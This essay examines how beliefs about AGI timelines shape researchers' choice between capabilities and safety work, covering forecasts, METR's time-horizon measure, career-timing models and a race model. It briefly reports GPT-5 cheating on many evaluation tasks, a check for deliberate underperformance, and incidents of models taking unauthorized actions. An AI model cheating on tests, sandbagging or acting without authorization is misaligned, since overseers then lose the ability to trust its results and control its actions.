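# How beliefs about AGI timelines affect researchers' choice between capabilities and safety work

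## What timelines, capabilities work and safety work are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. People who build and study AI disagree about when it will arrive. Some expect it in 2027, others around 2040 or later. Many of them also choose, at some point in their careers, between capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able, and safety work, which aims to prevent serious harm from them. Whether expecting AGI soon moves researchers toward one or the other is a factual question, separate from whether it should. A researcher might change jobs because of a forecast and be wrong to do so, or might stay despite having excellent reason to change.

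A person's *timelines* are their beliefs about when AGI will arrive. A single year is a poor summary of those beliefs because it leaves out the probability the person gives to earlier and later dates. Two researchers might both give even odds to AGI by 2040, while one gives it a 25% chance by 2029 and the other 2%. Anyone planning the next three years needs to know which 2029 estimate is right. *Short timelines* are expectations of AGI within about five years.

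Definitions of AGI also vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that match or outperform people at most economically valuable work across many fields. Other forecasters define it as matching what a typical person can do, or what the best person in each field can do, so a predicted date means little without the definition used.

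### The two kinds of work, and a job that is both

Capabilities work is research or engineering that mainly makes AI systems more capable. Much of it happens at frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable models. A researcher there might test a change to the training method on a small model and measure whether the model learns as much with less computing power. Changes that pass go into the next large training run. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, observes that the companies care mainly about whether a new method makes training more efficient or models smarter, and very little about theory for its own sake.

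Safety work is research, evaluation or policy work whose main aim is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. One example is the testing done by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR staff examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before release for the risk of catastrophic loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop the system. They used another AI to check GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. They judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, but caught the model cheating on many tasks. They also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions to make sure the test results were not misleading.

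Some jobs count as both capabilities work and safety work. The standard example is training models from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the original model so that its answers get high scores from the second. This is alignment, the part of safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. It also turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions, which is most of what paying customers want. The two categories can overlap because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its aim. Any headcount of the two fields therefore depends on how it classifies people who do both.

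### Forecasts in late 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes two AGI thresholds. *Minimal AGI* is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. *Full AGI* covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories or composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and put full AGI three to six years after it. On November 25, 2026, Legg gave a higher, provisional estimate of 65% for minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

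Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, now expects AGI in two to three years. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) reported in October that his earlier range was three to five. He is forecasting something more demanding than minimal AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) gives the definition as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. It also describes a proposed "Einstein Test" of whether a system that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Legg's earlier spacing between minimal and full AGI would put full AGI in the early 2030s, so Hassabis's forecast is bolder than Legg's, even though their headline years are similar.

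In an essay of November 13, Patel predicts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was the main reason for the change. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics at which AI does best, because a company can run a new training recipe and see whether it works. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

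Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, estimates a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a longer timeline, with a median of 2040 for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought him together with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. They disagree mostly about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find better ways to do AI research on a fixed stock of chips and data, the improved systems find further improvements faster, and about ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil gives this a 10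 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both think even Erdil's estimate is high enough to require a serious plan. A survey that sorted respondents by median alone would group Erdil with people who think the next few years are safe, even though he gives substantial probability to a short timeline.

The big survey of the field already looks dated beside these forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller survey a year earlier had put the 50% year at 2060. The 2023 survey defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That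 is a much higher bar than Legg's minimal AGI, which explains some of the gap between 2047 and 2028.

Question wording accounts for more of the variation in forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50% year was 2116, later than for every task, although a machine that can do every task would seemingly be able to do every job. Even on the question about tasks, respondents who named a year for a fixed probability gave a 50% date 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a fixed year gave one 34 years away. Any study that compares researchers' timelines with their jobs will have this noise in its timeline data.

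Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. The comparison covers only a short period, and nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself.

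### METR's measure of task length

A good deal of the argument about dates runs through one statistic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model. In simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

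p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A demand for 80% reliability shortens the horizon a lot; with *b* equal to 1, it drops to a quarter of *h*.

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. By November 20, 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. From 2019 through 2025 it had doubled a little less than twice a year, which is less than fourfold annual growth, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the horizon would be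 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, after a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, Cotra thought that guess was much too low. The November figure is close to the original guess, but the tasks had changed, so the two are only loosely comparable.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal amounts of progress. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes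 are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The larger doubt is about how well models do work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful; models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tried six current models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

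Company data point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 46% figure implies a horizon on everyday research much nearer to 3 hours than to 27. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, popular extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. Naam criticizes the extrapolations more than METR's own measurements. From this evidence, a researcher could expect AGI in 2028 if they think skill on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of research, or in 2040 if they doubt it.

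### When timelines and jobs go together

Suppose researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to do safety work. Their timelines may have led them to choose it. For example, an engineer reads METR's November figures, starts to expect AGI by 2029, and moves to a safety team. If this is common, researchers should change their forecasts before they change jobs. Safety teams will then gain members with short timelines, even if nobody changes their forecast after joining. This is a selection effect, a pattern caused by who enters a group.

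Alternatively, the job may have changed the belief. Staff at a frontier company see models before the public does and work with colleagues who expect AGI soon. A new employee's forecast could shorten within months, for a good reason, such as better information, or a poor one, such as the pleasure of thinking their work is about to matter enormously. Todd's finding that company leaders came closest is consistent with their having better information, but also with selection. Still, Sarma and colleagues report that co-workers who share a background and see the same evidence often disagree sharply about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be.

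A third factor, such as concern about risk, could also drive both. Worried people may read more about AI progress and come to expect AGI sooner, and their worry may separately draw them to safety work. Suppose half of a hypothetical group of 100 researchers are worried. Among the worried, 60% have short timelines and 60% do safety work; among the rest, both figures are 20%. Within each half, researchers with short and longer timelines are equally likely to do safety work. But in the whole group, 20 of the 40 researchers with short timelines do safety work (50%), compared with 20 of the 60 with longer timelines (33%). A survey that didn't measure worry would find that short timelines go with safety work, even though a campaign to shorten researchers' timelines would not lead any of them to switch to it.

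Asking the same people repeatedly, about worry as well as dates, would help to separate these explanations. A single round of questions mostly cannot.

A belief about timelines can change which job a researcher takes without pushing them toward safety work. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because they differ in values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk. Researchers also respond differently, and they hold four main views. Some think short timelines call for safety work now, because the research takes time and little time is left. Others think short timelines call for a job inside a frontier company, close to the people who will train and release the most important models. More optimistic researchers see short timelines as a reason to build AI faster, since delay postpones its benefits or lets a less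 careful developer take the lead. A fourth group thinks that timelines should not decide the choice, and that a researcher's own abilities and the value of the work across many possible AGI dates should count for more.

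## The view that short timelines call for safety work now

If AGI might arrive in 2029, any method for controlling it has to be ready by then, and only people who start soon can help to produce one. Researchers who take that possibility seriously can't leave the problem to people who are still at school, as they could if they were confident that AGI was 20 years away. Holders of this view conclude that a researcher who comes to expect AGI soon should move to safety work now, even if capabilities work is more interesting or pays better.

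The small size of the field strengthens the case. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod, suggested that safety may be more neglected if timelines are short, because fewer people will have worked on it by the time it is needed. Each person's work would then matter more. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. These are rough estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. One commenter noticed that the figures for earlier years were higher in the new dataset than in the previous one, and inferred that the current count was probably 50 to 100% too low as well.

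The technical side of AI safety was growing by about 21% a year and the rest of the field by about 30%. That may be slower than the growth of AI research as a whole. In May 2026 Benjamin Todd told 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation Todd co-founded, that the AI research workforce had been growing by 30 or 40% a year.

Useful work is also easier to do for a near date. If AGI arrives in 2028, it will probably descend from today's language models, and one of today's frontier companies will probably build it. A researcher can test a method for detecting deception on current models and reasonably hope the results will carry over. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists this predictability alongside neglectedness as a reason to plan for early dates. A researcher planning for 2035 knows much less about what AGI will look like or who will build it. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026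 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the network design behind them.

### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on timing

The formal version of this view grew out of an argument for waiting. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) examined when an hour of work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. Ord's main reason for delay was "nearsightedness". The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. A person who spends ten years on AI safety may find they worked on the wrong part of the problem, or on something mainstream researchers would have solved anyway.

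Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Choosing a better direction for the field, building skills and recruiting people have lasting or compounding benefits, and Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that must be done in many successive stages also needs an early start, though Ord was unsure how many years this adds. Experts surveyed at the time gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. Ord therefore recommended giving more weight to direction, skills and growth for a decade, then doing more of the research on specific risks. Specific research done in 2014 might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

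With AGI perhaps three years away, the same considerations favor research, because new recruits have little time to recruit anyone else and the danger is close enough to study. The decade that Ord set aside for groundwork also ended in 2024.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that even in 2014 nobody could be sure AGI was at least 25 years away. Only people already in the field can work on the risks of early AGI, whereas many others will get a chance to work on the risks of late AGI. A small chance of early AGI might therefore deserve a larger share of today's effort than it would based on its probability alone.

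The mathematics depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose nobody knows whether a problem will take a hundred person-years or a million. A reasonable guess is that each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it, so that going from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of total work, and one extra person-year adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work that anyone does on the problem before the deadline. The value of an extra person-year aimed at a given scenario is proportional to

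*v* = *p* × *n* / *r*

where *p* is the probability of the scenario and *n* is how well people can aim their work at it today. To compare AI that comes soon (*S*) with AI that comes later (*L*), Cotton-Barratt divides one value by the other:

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

"Soon" here meant roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and "later" meant 20 to 70 years, so even "soon" extends well beyond short timelines. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that work on early AI was 1.5 times as well aimed, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplied together, these give 3.3, so extra work on early AI came out about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI.

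That figure is weak evidence because the estimates varied so much. Estimates of the ratio of total work alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. Combining the lowest answers for every term gives a ratio of 0.12, while combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one colleague's numbers to another's might reverse the conclusion.

Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption about growth, that work today attracts more work tomorrow. Suppose that raising the total by 1% now keeps it 1% higher permanently. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so the early scenario loses its advantage. The comparison then depends on the ratio of probabilities, 0.22, times the ratio of past work on the two problems, which the same group put at 3. The product is 0.66, which makes work on late AI worth about 50% more than work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt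 expected the truth to be somewhere between the two models and drew only a tentative conclusion in favor of early scenarios. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, later modeled when to spend money and also favored doing more now.

### An illustration with 2,000 workers

The numbers in this example are only an illustration. Suppose 2,000 people now work on safety, which is roughly the 2025 count after a correction for the people it missed, and that their number grows by 20% a year. If AGI arrives after three years, they will have done

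2,000 + 2,400 + 2,880 = 7,280 person-years

of work. If it arrives after 15 years, the total is

2,000 × (1.2^15 − 1) / 0.2 ≈ 144,000 person-years.

Because the value of an extra person-year falls in proportion to the total, one person-year counts about 20 times as much in the three-year case. Consider a researcher who gives a 10% chance to AGI after three years and a 50% chance to AGI after 15, ignoring the other 40%. If a person-year in the 15-year case counts as 1, the three-year case has a weight of 0.10 × 20 = 2 and the 15-year case 0.50 × 1 = 0.5. The early scenario therefore matters four times as much to this researcher's choice of work, although it is only a fifth as likely. The gap is wider if work on the early scenario is also better targeted.

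The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the illustration | Scenario with more weight |
| --- | --- |
| No change | AGI in 3 years, by about 4 to 1 |
| The field grows by 30% a year | AGI in 3 years, by about 8 to 1 |
| The field stays at 2,000 people | Neither |
| Value falls with the square root of total work | AGI in 15 years, by about 1.1 to 1 |
| Returns do not diminish | AGI in 15 years, by 5 to 1 |
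| Today's work causes the field's growth | AGI in 15 years, by 5 to 1 |

Returns don't diminish when each unit of work does as much good as the one before. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of trash, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount they remove. For work like that, the number of other people helping doesn't matter, so a researcher should go by probability alone. Some safety work is probably a bit like this. For example, twice as many people reading through a model's answers for signs of cheating can cover twice as many answers. Finding out how to make a model honest is more like the problem of unknown difficulty that Cotton-Barratt had in mind, though nobody has measured the returns. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the results of both models depended quite a bit on the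 logarithm.

The last row of the table matters more for a researcher's decision. If the field grows because politicians, students and professors see what AI can do and become alarmed, it will grow whether or not one more person joins this year, and the early scenario keeps its extra weight. If it grows because today's safety researchers teach and recruit the next ones, an early entrant's work multiplies over 15 years and the advantage disappears. Recent demand seems to come largely from outside the field. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly 20-fold in three years as the idea of transformative AI became more mainstream. But MATS was there to receive them only because people already in the field had founded it, so the truth again lies between the two models.

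### Work that takes years to pay off

In the illustration, a project that needs five years is worth nothing if AGI arrives after three. A person-year spent on it has a weight of 0.5, from the late scenario alone, compared with 2.5 for a person-year of research that helps in both scenarios. The slow project therefore has to achieve five times as much per person-year to be the better choice. Most of that gap comes from neglectedness, and very little from the risk of being too late, which would take away only a sixth of the project's value if all person-years counted equally.

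Some slow projects might meet that threshold. Ord's examples of slow projects in *Broad Timelines* include founding a research field, building an organisation, completing a PhD and rising to a senior position in government. Ord accepts that work on near scenarios is more neglected and more concrete, but told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value to the chance that AI comes first, and still easily be the better choice if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. With the illustration's numbers, a tenfold advantage would be enough but a threefold one would not.

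A 2026 career essay, *Timelines to what*, works through a smaller decision of this kind, whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. It assumes the degree makes a person 40% more effective from 2029 until the end of 2036, when the benefit runs out. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options have equal effect, since seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect.

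The essay then replaces the single date with a spread of dates on which the most important decisions about AI might be made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed rough figures of 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% after that. On those figures the degree is the better choice, because the student gives up 15 points of importance and gains 18, which is 40% of the 45 points for 2029 to 2036.

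Finally, the essay accounts for neglectedness and predictability by counting work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 one third as heavily. After rescaling, the years before 2029 have 44% of the total weight, and the degree is clearly the worse choice. The multiplier of three is a crude adaptation of answers to a different question in a 2024 survey, and the essay acknowledges that it could be totally wrong, but any multiplier above 1.2 makes the degree the worse choice. The result depends more on the assumed benefit of the degree, which would have to double the student's yearly impact to break even with a multiplier of three.

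Another argument for preparing for an early date is that people who do so and turn out to be wrong can still start a longer project afterwards, whereas people who wrongly prepare for a late date get no second chance. Todd told 80,000 Hours that people who plan for the short scenario probably won't have closed off too many options if it doesn't happen. This is mostly right for an individual, but a treaty or research field that takes 15 years to build will be late if everyone waits until 2031 to begin.

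The field could also lose credibility. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that a movement which seemed sure of early AI would look silly if AI didn't arrive by the expected date, and would then find it harder to get attention for scenarios in which it arrives later. The same fear keeps individuals from working on early scenarios, because even if they are right to take a small chance seriously, years of their work will usually seem wasted in hindsight.

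### Whether late starters have time to train

One objection is that someone who needs four years of training can't help if AGI is three years away. Todd raised this about college students, who might not have graduated by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government post may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so students might do better to plan for AGI arriving later.

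The illustration extends to this case. A student who starts safety work now contributes three years if AGI comes early, for a weighted value of 3 × 2 = 6, and 15 years if it comes late, for 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, which totals 13.5. A student who first trains for ten years and becomes ten times as able contributes nothing if AGI comes early, but contributes five years if it comes late, for 5 × 10 × 0.5 = 25. Training first is therefore worth more, even though the early scenario has four times the weight.

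But the comparison assumes the student who starts now learns nothing on the job. If ten years of safety work made that student five times as able in the last five years, the total would rise to 23.5 and the two plans would be nearly equal. So the objection is strong for careers where people can't contribute until they reach a senior post, and much weaker where they learn by doing the work. It also matters less for people who already have the skills.

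Career advisers have responded to short timelines by recommending shorter preparation. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* announced the organisation's narrower focus and asked readers to consider shortening the time before their work has an impact, whatever cause they work on. The organisation made the change because it thought something like AGI could plausibly arrive within several years, and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were set. It still didn't think that everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

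80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* advises readers who can't get a relevant job immediately to identify and acquire the minimum extra skills, connections and credentials they need. It advises people starting their careers to look for an entry-level job or fellowship where they can learn quickly, or to spend one to three years building a skill. Three years is a long time if AGI may arrive by 2030, so the advice makes sense only for readers who also give substantial weight to later dates. In 2026, Todd compromised by planning for a date somewhat later than the short scenario, when a person's growing ability to help no longer makes up for the field becoming more crowded. That point comes later for most students than for established professionals.

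Experienced people can move much faster. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says that strong software engineers could apply immediately for roles contributing to empirical safety research, even without a machine learning background. Todd said that the organisation had seen many people make dramatic career changes within months, usually after a short course, many conversations with people in the field, a small project to show employers, and a lot of applications. These successes don't show what share of people who try will manage it. Todd also said that many of the jobs are very competitive, and MATS's acceptance rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Many people trying to switch may be held back mainly by the limited number of places, and an extra year of study won't necessarily get them one.

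*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, an October 2025 essay, argues that the miscalibration is worst for mid-career professionals who would give up a lot by switching, and less severe for people early in their careers. This complicates the reply to the retraining objection, because the people who could be useful soonest are often those with the most to lose if the move fails.

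Machine-learning researchers who now do capabilities work are in the best position to move into safety work. They already know how to train models, run experiments and read the results, and much of safety research uses the same skills for a different aim. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers to change course, had decades of such experience. A capabilities researcher who needs three months to get up to speed loses only a twelfth of a three-year window, so short timelines give this group much more reason to switch than to worry that it's too late.

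## The view that short timelines call for work inside the frontier companies

Some people think short timelines mean that machine-learning researchers who choose safety work should do it at a frontier company. An early AGI will probably come from one of today's companies, whose staff will decide how to train it, which tests it must pass and when to release it, quite possibly before legislators have acted. The staff will also be able to study it first. And a safety method protects nobody until someone applies it to the AGI, which outsiders can't do. The argument is much weaker if AGI is 20 years away.

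Many people add that a careful company can do good only if its models are among the best. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. This claim extends the argument from safety jobs to capabilities jobs, because if it is true, an engineer who makes a careful company's training more efficient indirectly helps safety.

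### Access to the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the need for safety research on frontier models is a major reason the company exists. It argues that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. Debate, for example, has AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for a judge, which helps only if they argue well. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them would produce convincing evidence of it.

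The company acknowledged that safety research at the frontier might speed up the deployment of dangerous systems, but also that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying models far behind the frontier.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks access to frontier models is worth much more now than it was in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. It describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. This strengthens the case for taking a safety job at a frontier company today, but it also suggests that working at the frontier in 2023 taught researchers less about these risks than one might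 have hoped.

Researchers don't always have to join a company to get access. Anyone can study released models, and METR examined GPT-5 before its release. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to training processes as well as finished models, and Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. These evaluators can report a problem in a training run but have no authority to fix it, so the chance to apply safety methods is a stronger reason to join a company than access is.

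### Influence on other companies

Anthropic also hopes to change how its competitors behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt Anthropic's published safety methods and copy its practices to compete for staff. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. However, Amodei has a stake in this claim, and a company that becomes interested in a practice may not adopt it.

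Amodei writes that the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still influence others this way, though less strongly. A careful company can therefore accept some delay, since it won't lose all its influence by falling a little behind.

Anthropic has since delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a passage from the November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The passage calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities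 to alignment and safety.

Ordinary employees may have some influence too. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to the letter, while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorized actions. The incidents were themselves a reason to pause, so it's hard to say how much the letter added. On August 28, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model.

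### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, after nearly seven years spent largely on the risks of advanced AI. His new job was to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Carlsmith thinks advanced AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try.

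Carlsmith joined Anthropic because a frontier company is unusually well placed to do alignment research on the strongest models and share the results, demonstrate frightening model behavior, set an example in testing for danger, and switch a great deal of AI labor to safety work at the right time. His best guess is that these opportunities outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race. He is less sure of this than he would like, and is wary of relying on the company to act well when doing so would cripple its business.

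He might take the job even if he thought Anthropic did more harm than good. Someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to add to the harm, but their particular work may reduce it. He thinks several safety researchers he knows are reducing harm at companies he trusts less than Anthropic.

Carlsmith takes several objections seriously. Instructions for Claude may matter little if the main danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions. Anthropic may already employ too many of the field's best people. Critics also say that people who want to restrain AI development should work outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist restraint. He replies that a slowdown is useful largely because it buys time for safety research, and that companies can help bring one about by sharing evidence of danger.

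The job could also bias him. He accepted company shares, at least for now, although they could lose value if Anthropic chose safety over sales. He got permission to write publicly without the company's approval, except about his work there, and would see losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. These precautions help, but they still depend on him to notice any bias of his own.

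His argument is for one safety job that suits his background, and it would justify few of the capabilities jobs at the same company.

### How a race makes the winner less safe

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of why even worried developers might take risks. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

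A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

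*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

When *μ* is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the probability of disaster when *μ* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas for three assumptions about what teams know.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
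| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more knowledge all make the winner less safe. The effect of knowledge surprised the researchers. A higher *μ* lowers the risk because skill then matters more than cutting corners. But adding teams can reduce the risk when *μ* is high and teams know only their own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win against a larger field.

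Frontier companies can test one another's released models, so the last column is probably the closest to their situation. In that column, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead, *Δ*. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking if *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.3.

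A careful company with a large lead could thus be much safer. But the *e* in this calculation is the second team's enmity. If enmity varied between teams, which the paper doesn't model, a second-placed company that didn't much mind losing would also let the leader be safer, as long as no ruthless competitor was close behind. So the model doesn't imply that a careful company has to be in front to help.

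The model also assumes that precautions always slow a company down. Amodei's Race to the Top depends on some precautions making up for any delay by attracting staff and customers, as training from human feedback did by making AI models more useful. Where this happens, the model's predictions are too pessimistic. Even so, Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

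### Altman's argument for an early start

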